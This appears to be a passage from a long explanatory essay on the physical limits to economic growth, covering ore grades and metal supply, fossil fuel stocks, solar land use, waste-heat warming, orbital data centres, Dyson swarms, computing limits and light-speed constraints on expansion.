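Better technology can offset some of the extra energy needed to mine poorer ore, and Arndt and Philibert say it has prevented large increases in energy use. But in Chile, the largest copper producer, ore grades fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013 and the mines' energy use rose by 46%, though part of that rise may reflect higher output.

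### Skinner's mineralogical barrier

The geologist Brian Skinner proposed in 1976 that the cost of extracting scarce metals jumps at some point as ores get poorer, rather than rising smoothly throughout. In rich deposits, copper forms its own mineral grains, usually combined with sulphur. A mill can crush the rock and float these grains off in froth. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms take the place of other atoms inside common silicate minerals, so crushing cannot separate them. A plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically.

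Skinner thought that little material lies between ore deposits and ordinary rock. For copper, the gap is at a grade of around 0.1%, and below it the energy needed to extract the metal would be an estimated 100 to 1,000 times higher. Average rock contains only about 0.004% copper, according to LibreTexts' *Metallic Resources*, so producing one tonne of copper would take about 25,000 tonnes of rock.

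Producing the world's copper takes about 0.85 EJ a year, at today's 37 MJ per kilogram. A hundredfold increase would raise this to 85 EJ, about an eighth of all the energy people use, and a thousandfold increase would take more than the whole supply. *Earth resources* (Skinner, 1979) lists tin, tungsten, silver, lead and zinc among the metals that people will eventually have to extract from common rock. The barrier does not apply to iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium, titanium or manganese, which are abundant enough to form ores of every grade.

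Geologists disagree about how much the barrier matters. *Can ultimate recoverable resources (URRs) be assessed?* (2023) describes two camps. One treats metals as a fixed stock and has used Skinner's curve to predict a copper shortage. The other expects rising costs to lead to new methods that nobody can foresee, as happened with fracking for oil and gas. The energy figures are only estimates, since nobody produces copper from ordinary silicate rock.

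### Copper for a larger economy

Copper, unlike fuel, can be reused. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in buildings, cables and machines, so an economy that stopped growing could recycle most of what it needed. But an economy that doubled in size while using the same amount of copper per unit of output would need about 800 million tonnes of newly mined copper, as much as people have mined in all of history.

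Binder uses data on the size and grade of known deposits to estimate how far grades would fall.

| Size of economy | Total copper ever mined (million tonnes) | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 1,600 | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 4,000 | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 8,000 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful. Past production and all the resources in the USGS estimate total 5.6 billion tonnes, enough for an economy only seven times as large as today's. Beyond that, miners would need deposits that geologists do not yet expect to find, or would have to mine ordinary rock. Binder also thinks the smooth trend probably breaks down near this point.

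An economy short of copper could switch to aluminium, which makes up 8% of the Earth's crust. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness but has a third of the density. To conduct equally well, an aluminium wire therefore needs 1.6 times the cross-section but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium, and motors wound with it are only about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper. Flanagan lists other substitutes, including optical fibre for telephone cables, plastic for water pipes, and steel or titanium for heat exchangers.

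Smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity, about 15 MWh per tonne. But smelting enough to replace all the copper that mines now produce, at half the weight, would take about 170 TWh a year, or 0.6% of the world's electricity. Copper supply is therefore a weak limit on the size of the economy, because aluminium can replace copper if equipment is made somewhat bulkier.

Iron matters more than copper to an economy that is building factories, and it is plentiful. Known resources exceed 800 billion tonnes of ore, compared with 2.5 billion mined each year, and the equipment needed per tonne would rise by at most 40% in an economy ten times as large. Production of some rare metals is much harder to expand. Mines produce only seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year, which is enough for about 19 GW of one type of hydrogen plant, but another type needs none. The strongest heat-resistant magnets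 contain dysprosium, and magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong, measured by stored energy.

Binder calculates that if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc required two to three times as much equipment, the economy's growth rate would fall only slightly, from 0.79 to about 0.77 per year. This calculation covers the first few doublings of the economy. In an economy 300 times the size of today's, scarce metals could play only a small role in most products.

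### Oil, gas and coal

Fuel is different from metal because burning it destroys it. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, and Binder estimates that another 1,500 billion are recoverable. He also estimates that about a third of the oil extracted so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today. Building as much again would take another 500 billion barrels, plus whatever cars, ships and chemical plants used in the meantime.

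| Size of economy | Oil needed (billion barrels) | Gas needed (trillion cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 700–1,000 | 75 |
| 5 times | 2,500–3,500 | 300 |
| 10 times | More than any estimate Binder considers | 675 |
| *Still recoverable* | *1,500* | *790* |

Oil would run short when the economy reached between two and five times its current size. Its price would rise earlier, because Middle Eastern producers can break even at $27 a barrel, while Arctic producers need $90. These estimates assume that industry keeps using oil as it does now, but companies already make liquid fuel from gas and coal on a commercial scale, and electric motors can replace many engines.

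The limit set by oil also depends on which oil one counts. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses an IEA estimate of about 6,200 billion barrels, four times Binder's figure. If companies could extract all of that, oil could support a fivefold increase, though at a much higher cost.

Coal is abundant enough that geology would not limit its use in an economy ten times the size of today's, but Binder thinks burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for coal, oil and gas add up to about 640,000 EJ, or a thousand years of energy at today's rate of use. An economy using energy 300 times as fast would exhaust these fuels in less than three and a half years.

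### Materials for solar power

A much larger economy would therefore have to run on sunlight or nuclear energy. Binder calculated how much of each element his thin-film solar design would need, counting its cables and iron-air batteries. The quantities are in millions of tonnes, and the largest system would cover all the world's land.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Resources |
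|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | At most 0.19 | No estimate |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | Over 90,000 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | No estimate |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | Over 350 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | Over 2,000 |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 |
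| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | Over 260,000 |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | Over 7,500,000 |

A system that matched today's world energy use would fit within the reserves of every element. A 100 TW system would need more caesium and iodine than their reserves contain. Seawater could supply plenty of iodine at a higher cost, and Binder expects that engineers could design the light-absorbing layers without caesium. Tin would run short before the system reached 1,000 TW. By Binder's figures, a 1,000 TW system would also need almost twice the reserves of nickel, and one covering all land would need more than four times the known resources, though he does not mention nickel as a problem. Most of the nickel is in the batteries, so a very large system would need either a different battery or nickel from the sea floor.

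Each part of this system lasts only one year, so the table also assumes nearly perfect recycling. If a 1,000 TW system lost 5% of its copper every time robots replaced the equipment, it would need 44 million tonnes of new copper a year, about twice what all mines produce now.

### Sunlight on land

The Earth intercepts about 174,000 TW of sunlight, nearly 9,000 times the energy people use. Clouds and air reflect or absorb a large part of it, and Binder's panels would turn the 200 watts per square metre that reach a sunny site into 40 watts of electricity. At that rate, covering all of the world's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land would yield about 6,000 TW.

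This is about 300 times today's energy use of 20 TW. Reaching it would take log₂(300), or 8.2, doublings, which is about ten years at a doubling time of 1.2 years.

| Area covered | Power (TW) | Times today's energy use | Doublings left | Years at a 1.2-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of land | 60 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10% of land | 600 | 30 | 4.9 | 6 |
| One third of land | 2,000 | 100 | 6.6 | 8 |
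| All land | 6,000 | 300 | 8.2 | 10 |
| All land and sea | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 12 |

The panels would produce less than 6,000 TW, because much of the land is cloudier or closer to the poles than a good solar site. Storing power for the night would use about another quarter of it. But electricity is more useful than fuel. Binder assumes one unit of electricity can replace three units of fossil fuel, which could add as many as one and a half doublings of useful energy. More efficient panels might add another doubling. None of these corrections changes the time by more than about two years.

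Solar panels could also float on the sea. They cost more than panels on land and would have to survive storms, and even if they worked as well, they would provide less than two further doublings.

### How waste heat warms the planet

Nuclear fusion doesn't depend on sunlight, but the heat it produces would still limit how much energy people could use on Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans contain enough deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors would burn, to supply energy at today's rate for 25 billion years. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, however, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space.

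The rate of radiation follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law. A surface at an absolute temperature T, measured in kelvin (K), radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The Earth's temperature is steady when this equals the sunlight it absorbs:

S(1 − a)/4 = σT⁴.

Here S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,361 watts per square metre, and a is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3. The equation divides by four because a sphere has four times the area of its shadow. The left side comes to 238 watts per square metre, which makes T, the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, 255 K. The ground is about 33 °C warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat near it.

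If people release an extra q watts per square metre from a source other than sunlight, the temperature rises until the planet radiates that away too:

T = 255 × (1 + q/238)^(1/4).

For small amounts of heat, a 1% increase in the energy the Earth must radiate raises its temperature by a quarter of 1%, or about 0.6 °C. One percent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, or 1,200 TW over the whole Earth, which is 60 times today's energy use.

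| New heat | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Times today's energy use | Years at a 1.2-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 TW | 1% | 0.6 °C | 60 | 7 |
| 6,000 TW | 5% | 3 °C | 300 | 10 |
| 12,000 TW | 10% | 6 °C | 600 | 11 |
| 100,000 TW | 82% | 41 °C | 5,000 | 15 |
| 260,000 TW | 214% | 85 °C | 13,000 | 16 |

Feedbacks would probably at least double the smaller figures, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares a similar formula with detailed climate simulations of heat from industry in the United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

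Waste heat from human energy use now comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap about 2.7.

### Why solar power adds less heat

Sunlight that hits the ground mostly turns into heat, with or without solar panels. A panel converts part of that energy into electricity, which becomes heat in a factory or a data centre instead. Nuclear reactors add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms, and satellites that beamed power down would add heat by bringing in sunlight that would have missed the Earth.

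Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for this reason. That is too simple, because solar panels are usually darker than the ground they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that the extra heat from solar power is

(A − A_s)/(1 − A_s)

times the power collected, where A is the albedo before and A_s the albedo of the panel. With A at 0.3 and a perfectly black panel, this is 0.3, so solar power would add less than a third as much heat as the same amount of nuclear energy.

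Their formula assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into electricity, which makes solar power look better than it is. Binder's panels would deliver 40 watts of electricity per square metre from 200 watts of sunlight. If they reflect 10% of the light and replace grassland that reflected 20%, they absorb an extra 20 watts per square metre, or half a watt of heat for each watt of electricity. In a bright desert that reflects 35%, the extra heat is 50 watts, more than the electricity they deliver. The real effect is somewhat smaller because air and clouds would have absorbed some of the reflected light.

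Nuclear power is even worse, because a power station that turns 40% of its heat into electricity produces 2.5 watts of heat for each watt it delivers. Supplying 6,000 TW of electricity from fusion would add 15,000 TW of heat and warm the planet by 7.5 °C before feedbacks. Beaming the same power from space would add at least 6,000 TW and warm it by 3 °C. Solar panels covering all land, if they were on average 10 percentage points darker than the ground, would add 3,000 TW and warm it by about 1.6 °C.

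Fusion therefore does little to raise the limit on the economy's size. If people accepted 0.6 °C of extra warming, fusion could supply about 480 TW of electricity, which is less than solar panels on a tenth of the Earth's land could supply.

Balbi and Lingam mention ways to offset the heat, such as reflective particles in the atmosphere or sunshades in space. To offset 1,200 TW, these would have to block about 0.7% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, leaving slightly less for solar panels. Moving industry into space would avoid the problem altogether.

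### How soon growth would overheat the Earth

The best-known calculation of this kind is Murphy's, which assumes that energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year, close to its historical rate, or tenfold each century. Waste heat would then bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy uses this result to show that such growth has to stop, and he expects other limits to end it before waste heat becomes a real concern. For an economy that doubled every 1.2 years, the same calculation gives 16 years.

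Balbi and Lingam study much lower temperatures. They take a rise of 6 °C as one danger point, based on computer models in which rapid warming of that size sets off a chain of extinctions across the world. Another is a rise of 42 °C, at which a planet could begin to lose its water to space. They find that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

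They count those 1,000 years from the start of exponential growth, which they place around 1800 for the Earth. Energy use has grown about 30-fold since then. If it grew 1% a year from today's 20 TW, it would reach 12,000 TW, and so cause 6 °C of warming, in about 640 years. Cutting the heat from each unit of energy by 90% would postpone this by 230 years at that rate, but by only four years if energy use doubled every 1.2 years.

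Two papers from April 2026 connect waste heat to AI and give far shorter times. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth to the boiling point in 67 years. Their physics is much the same as Murphy's, but they assume that all human energy use grows by 15% a year, the recent rate for data centres. Data centres account for only about 0.3% of that energy. If only their energy use grew at 15%, reaching the same limit would take about 106 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is not a forecast of AI's energy use.

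*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives a "6.5-year countdown" to a critical threshold. The figure is the heat needed to warm the oceans' upper layer by another 0.3 °C, divided by the rate at which the Earth is now gaining heat. Greenhouse gases cause that gain, so the countdown is not evidence about AI's waste heat. All human energy use equals about 3% of the gain, and data centres' energy use equals less than 0.01%. The paper describes AI's heat as a minor factor at present but suggests that it could shorten the countdown to four or five years. To do that, AI would have to release at least 200 TW on average, ten times the world's energy use.

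### Ecosystems and land

A growing economy would compete with farms, forests and wildlife long before solar panels filled the land. Murphy argues that ecological damage is already accumulating, which suggests that the economy has passed the size that nature can sustain. Damage often shows up decades after its cause, so an economy can grow well beyond a safe size before anyone notices, and then have to shrink. This is a good reason to be cautious about fast growth in particular. If damage took ten years to become visible and the economy doubled every 1.2 years, the economy would be more than 300 times larger by then. But Murphy does not calculate a safe size, which depends on how the economy produces things as well as how much it produces.

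Arndt and Philibert consider mining's share of land use, water use and biodiversity loss relatively small. Copper production now uses about 4.6 billion tonnes of ore a year. Producing ten times as much copper from ore with a grade of 0.15% would take about 150 billion tonnes a year, 33 times as much ore as now. Replacing copper with aluminium would avoid most of that digging, but mining the same ore carefully would not.

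Land is the more serious conflict, because farming already takes up about a third of it. An automated economy might grow food on less land and put its solar panels in deserts, but deserts have their own wildlife, and dark panels add the most heat there. How much land panels may cover is a political decision, and that limit could take effect much earlier than the limit on sunlight. If governments allowed panels on 3% of the land, the panels would supply 180 TW, nine times today's energy use. An economy that doubled every 1.2 years would reach that limit in about four years instead of ten, unless it turned to the sea or to nuclear power.

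## Energy, computation and distance beyond the Earth

The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts. Industry in space could use some of the rest, and its waste heat would not warm the planet. An economy that had run out of room for solar panels on Earth would have good reason to expand into space, if it could get machines and materials there.

### Sunlight, materials and heat in space

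Above the atmosphere, a panel that always faces the Sun receives 1,361 watts per square metre, almost seven times the average at a sunny site on the ground. Satellites in certain orbits over the poles stay in sunlight nearly all year, so they hardly need batteries.

Reaching an orbit 600 km up takes at least 34 MJ per kilogram, mostly to gain speed rather than height. Rockets use far more, because most of the fuel's energy goes into the exhaust. If a rocket uses ten times the minimum and a satellite generates 100 watts per kilogram, the satellite takes 39 days to generate the energy used to launch it. Even if all the satellites' energy went into launching more from the Earth, their number could not double in less than about 27 days, but launch energy alone would not prevent it from doubling every year.

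Material from smaller bodies takes much less energy to lift.

| Source | Mass (kg) | Least energy to escape its gravity (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 63 |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 9 |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² | 2.8 |
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.13 |

Asteroids look best by this measure, but a trip to one takes months or years, and long trips slow growth just as construction lags do. The Moon is only days away and has far more mass than all the asteroids together. Its rock contains plenty of silicon, aluminium and iron but little carbon or hydrogen. So far, spacecraft have brought back only samples from the Moon and asteroids.

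Cooling is harder in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A machine can only radiate it, and a flat radiator at 300 K loses at most 919 watts per square metre from its two faces. A one-gigawatt data centre would need 1.1 square kilometres of radiators, compared with 2.9 square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. Running the radiators at 350 K would nearly halve their area. The need for radiators adds weight to a space station or satellite, but it does not rule out large ones.

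### Orbital data centres in 2026

Computing is a natural first industry for space because a satellite can send back results instead of energy. Google is researching this idea through Project Suncatcher. Its first prototype, a satellite with four of the company's AI chips, went into orbit on 1 October 2026, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*. It will test how the chips withstand launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. In an earlier ground test, the chips still worked after nearly three times the radiation dose that Google expects over a five-year mission, according to TechRepublic's *Google’s ‘Project Suncatcher’ Aims to Power AI Data Centers from Space*.

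SpaceX has much larger plans. In January 2026 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses satellites, to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. It described the project as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses its star's whole energy output (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026)). The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. SpaceX must launch the first satellite by November 2033, half of the total by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026)). Launching the second half in two years would require almost 700 satellites a day. In March 2026 SpaceX had just over 10,000 satellites in orbit.

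The satellites in SpaceX's planned constellation of a million orbital data centres will be 70 to 75 metres across, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Even a full disc of solar panels 75 metres wide would generate only about 1.5 MW at 25% efficiency. A million satellites would therefore supply at most 1.5 TW, which is less than a tenth of the world's current energy use and about one 250-trillionth of the Sun's output.

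Low orbits may also become crowded. Amazon and the satellite company Viasat objected to the plan partly for this reason. SpaceX calculates in its reply, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), that the satellites' paths would fill only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km up. But about half of the satellites would fly in rings of more than 11,000 each, with only 4 km between neighbors, and the other half in orbits that cross one another. The small share of space used is not much reassurance, because fragments from a collision would spread beyond those paths.

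Launch costs fell from about $54,500 per kilogram in 1981 to $1,500 in 2021, according to PPC Land's *Google targets 2027 for space-based AI computing prototype launch*. Google expects them to fall below $200 by the mid-2030s. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, it says the yearly cost of launching a data centre would then be similar to the cost of electricity for one on the ground. A simple calculation gives a similar result. At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite that weighs 10 kg per kilowatt and lasts five years costs $400 per kilowatt per year, while electricity on the ground costs about $530 at six cents per kilowatt-hour.

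That comparison overstates the appeal of orbit, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. The IEA estimates that an advanced data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build, and that five years of electricity adds only about $2,600. Free sunlight would therefore save roughly 6% of the combined cost, and broken chips would be hard to repair. A better reason to go to orbit is to avoid waiting years for turbines and grid connections. Google's own study found no basic physical or economic barrier, but it listed cooling, communication with the ground and reliability as unsolved problems (Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025)).

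SpaceX expects its Starship rockets to eventually lift millions of tonnes a year. At 100 watts per kilogram, each million tonnes of satellites would add 100 GW, almost twice what all data centres used in 2025. But collecting the Sun's whole output with equipment that heavy would take 3.8 × 10²⁴ kg, nearly two-thirds of the mass of the Earth. A much larger space economy would need lighter collectors, made from material already in space.

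### The Sun's output as a ceiling

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 19 trillion times today's energy use of 20 TW. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to reach that level (log₂(1.9 × 10¹³) ≈ 44.1). The table shows how long growth would take to reach this ceiling and others. The figures for the galaxy and for all the galaxies that humanity could ever reach are from *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021).

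| Energy source | Power (watts) | Doublings from today | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at a 1.2-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that the Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13 | 390 | 16 |
| 1% of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 37 | 1,130 | 45 |
| All of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 44 | 1,330 | 53 |
| All stars in the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 81 | 2,430 | 97 |
| All stars in reachable galaxies | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 111 | 3,330 | 133 |

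The last two rows show arithmetic results that could not be achieved in practice. As Murphy points out, even light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could collect the energy of its stars within a few thousand years.

Other energy sources would not postpone the solar ceiling for long. According to Ord, stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. If engineers could somehow use up the whole Sun in this way over 1,000 years, the power would be almost a billion times the Sun's present output. An economy that doubled every 1.2 years would reach that level 36 years after reaching the solar ceiling.

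### Building a swarm of solar collectors

A Dyson swarm is a large number of separate solar collectors in orbit around a star. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes dismantling the planet Mercury to build one. Thin mirrors would focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells, which would send part of the power back to Mercury to lift more material.

Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and assume that:

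- the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight that reaches them as useful energy
- a tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, at 9 MJ per kilogram, and the rest goes into processing or is lost
- half of the material is suitable for collectors
- turning material into working collectors takes five years.

In "Eternity in Six Hours", Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury could be dismantled in 31 years to build a swarm of solar mirrors, with most of its mass removed in the last four. On their figures, the power from one square metre of mirror can lift enough material each year to make more than a hundred square metres. Without delays, the swarm would double every two days. With a five-year delay, the equation for construction lags gives a doubling time of eight to nine months. If lifting took ten times as much energy, doubling would still take only about 13 months, so the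 doubling time depends much more on the delay than on the energy needed for lifting.

The calculation leaves out how long it takes to build the mines, launchers and factories. In the final four years, these would have to handle about 30 billion times as much material each year as the world's iron mines do now. Building that much machinery in time is at least as hard as powering it.

Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core, but heat from the work itself would be a bigger problem. Lifting most of the planet in four years takes about 1.4 × 10²² watts. If lifting used one-tenth of the energy and the other nine-tenths turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 K to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Most of the processing would therefore have to happen in space. Even launchers that wasted only a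 tenth as much energy as they used for lifting would heat the surface to more than 4,000 K, unless the departing material carried the heat away.

Lighter mirrors would solve most of this problem. The design uses enough material for mirrors half a millimetre thick, although Armstrong and Sandberg expect the reflective film itself to be about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. If the mirrors and their supports averaged five thousandths of a millimetre in thickness, 1% of the material would be enough. Launchers with the same losses could lift that amount in ten years with the surface at about 1,100 K. The 31-year schedule is therefore unreliable as a forecast, but physics does not rule out building a swarm within decades.

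### The Landauer limit

Much of the energy in such an economy might go into computing, which has its own thermodynamic floor. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. This lowers the entropy (disorder) of the memory, so the entropy of its surroundings has to rise by at least as much. The computer must therefore release heat of at least

E = kT × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing the Sun's output by this energy gives about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second. If each operation erases ten bits and a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in Carlsmith's estimate, that is enough for about 10³¹ brains.

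A computer that used the Sun's whole output would also have to radiate that energy as heat. At 300 K, this would require a sphere with a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, a little beyond the orbit of Mars. Halving the temperature would double the number of bits the computer could erase per joule, but it would also multiply the radiating area by 16.

The limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, for example, has two inputs and one output. If the output is 0, any of three input combinations could have produced it. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so no law sets a minimum energy for each step. It can copy out its answer and then run the calculation backwards, which clears its memory without erasing information.

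A reversible computer needs extra memory for intermediate results and extra steps to undo them, and it must run slowly to keep friction and electrical losses small. Correcting errors still erases bits. The figure of 10⁴⁷ is therefore an upper limit for ordinary computing, and nobody knows how far practical reversible machines could exceed it.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a much higher limit, which Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes. One kilogram of matter could perform at most 10⁵¹ operations a second, thousands of times more than the Sun could power if each operation erased a bit. The two limits are compatible because Lloyd's computer is reversible and does not use up its energy. The design is unrealistic, however, because all of the computer's mass would have to become energy at around a billion degrees. Computers that doubled in performance every two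 years would reach Lloyd's limit in about 250 years. The physicists Krauss and Starkman found that such doubling could last at most 600 years, even for a civilisation that spread through space at the speed of light.

Ord discusses waiting as a way to do more computing with the same energy. Space is now at 2.7 K and cools as the universe expands. After about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of around 10⁻³⁰ K, and erasing a bit could then take far less energy. Ord treats this gain only as an upper bound, since hardware might never work at such temperatures. Other researchers dispute the benefit of waiting. Such a computer would also have to work extremely slowly to stay cold, so waiting could raise the total amount of computing but not the growth rate.

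### Remaining gains in chips and software

Today's chips are millions of times less energy-efficient than the Landauer limit allows. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much "effective compute" could grow. This measure counts better software as if it were extra hardware, so a program that gets the same result with half as many operations doubles effective compute.

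| Source of improvement | Possible increase | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹²-fold | AI could learn far more efficiently than people |
| Chip efficiency | 10⁶-fold | Chips approach the Landauer limit |
| Chip production, with energy from the Earth | 10⁵-fold | AI uses 10–30% of a much larger electricity supply |
| Chip production, with the Sun's whole output | A further 10⁹-fold | A complete swarm of collectors |

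Chips now perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. If each operation erases ten bits, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10¹⁹, or three million times as many. Present chip technology could improve efficiency only about 200-fold, so most of the gain would need new kinds of hardware. Reversible computing could raise the limit.

For chip production on the Earth, Forethought multiplies a 100-fold rise in AI's share of electricity by a 3,000-fold rise in energy supply. Solar panels on all land would supply about 300 times today's total energy use, or 1,800 times today's electricity. The 3,000-fold figure is therefore reasonable for electricity only if panels also cover part of the sea.

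The software estimate is the least certain. It assumes that a lifetime of human learning takes 10²⁴ operations, which is about what a brain performs in 30 years at Carlsmith's central estimate. Before GPT-6 existed, Forethought guessed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations. Matching human learning would cut that by a factor of 10⁵, if each operation in the model were as useful as one in the brain. Better data and algorithms than the brain's might reduce it by a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, which gives a middle estimate of 10¹² for the total reduction.

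Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so the first step alone could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The second step is a judgement about how far human learning is from perfect, and it can't be derived from physical law. Together, the gains in the table come to 10³², and 12 of those 32 powers of ten come from the uncertain software estimate.

### How the speed of light ends exponential growth

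Once an economy uses all of the Sun's energy, it can only grow by reaching other stars. If it expands in every direction at the speed of light, c, then after t years it has reached a volume of

V = (4/3)π(ct)³.

Its reachable resources grow at the rate

(1/V) × dV/dt = 3/t,

which is 2% a year after 150 years and 0.3% after 1,000. Ships that travel at a constant tenth of light speed reach only a thousandth of the volume, but the formula for the growth rate is still 3/t, because the speed cancels out.

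The formula assumes that stars are spread evenly through space, but the Milky Way is a disc about 100,000 light years across and only about 1,000 thick. Once expansion has reached the top and bottom of the disc, it can continue only sideways. The area covered then grows with t², and the growth rate falls to 2/t. Once expansion has covered the whole galaxy, it adds little for a long time, because the nearest other large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away. Over distances of more than about 300 million light years, galaxies are spread fairly evenly and the growth rate is again close to 3/t.

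| Time since expansion began | Region | Growth rate per year | Time to double again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 years | Nearby stars | 2% | 39 years |
| 1,000 years | Nearby stars, if spread evenly | 0.3% | 260 years |
| 10,000 years | Disc of the galaxy | 0.02% | 4,100 years |
| 1 billion years | Distant galaxies | 0.0000003% | 260 million years |

These rates limit how fast reachable resources can grow, but an economy could grow faster for a while if it had not yet used everything within reach. Suppose that ships leave at light speed when the Sun's output is fully in use, and that every star is as bright as the Sun. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year nearby, so about 0.017 × t³ stars are within reach after t years. An economy growing by 2.3% a year would need more stars than this after about 670 years. The true limit is lower, because most stars are much dimmer than the Sun.

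An economy that already used the Sun's full output and kept doubling every 1.2 years would run short of energy at once. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, and before a ship could reach it, the economy would need about 11 times the Sun's output. Distant settlements would also be of little use to industry at home, because a message to the nearest star and its reply would take more than eight years, and moving large amounts of material would take much longer.

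### The reachable universe

The expansion of the universe adds a final limit. The space between distant groups of galaxies is growing, so light has to travel farther to cross it. In the standard cosmological model, this expansion is speeding up, and these distances will eventually double every 12 billion years.

A simple version of the calculation treats the expansion as exponential from now on, at a rate H of 0.058 per billion years. If we measure distance by where galaxies are today, light that leaves now travels

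x(t) = (c/H) × (1 − e^(−Ht)).

However long it travels, this never exceeds c/H, or 17.3 billion light years. The growth rate of the volume reached is

3H/(e^(Ht) − 1),

which is almost exactly 3/t at first and falls much faster later. After 60 billion years it is about a ninth of 3/t. Ord's full calculation uses the actual history of the expansion and gives a maximum distance of 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5% of those we can observe.

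Sending ships that far might take little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a Dyson swarm could launch probes to every galaxy within reach at 80% of light speed using six hours of its energy output. They assume each probe carries a 30-gram self-copying machine on a 15-tonne rocket that slows it down on arrival. With a 500-tonne machine, the launches would take 11,400 years of output. The 30-gram figure is a guess based on seeds and acorns, and nobody has built a self-copying machine of any size that could start an industry from raw rock.

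Faster ships would reach many more galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast after launch, and the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass.

| Launch speed | Greatest distance (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |

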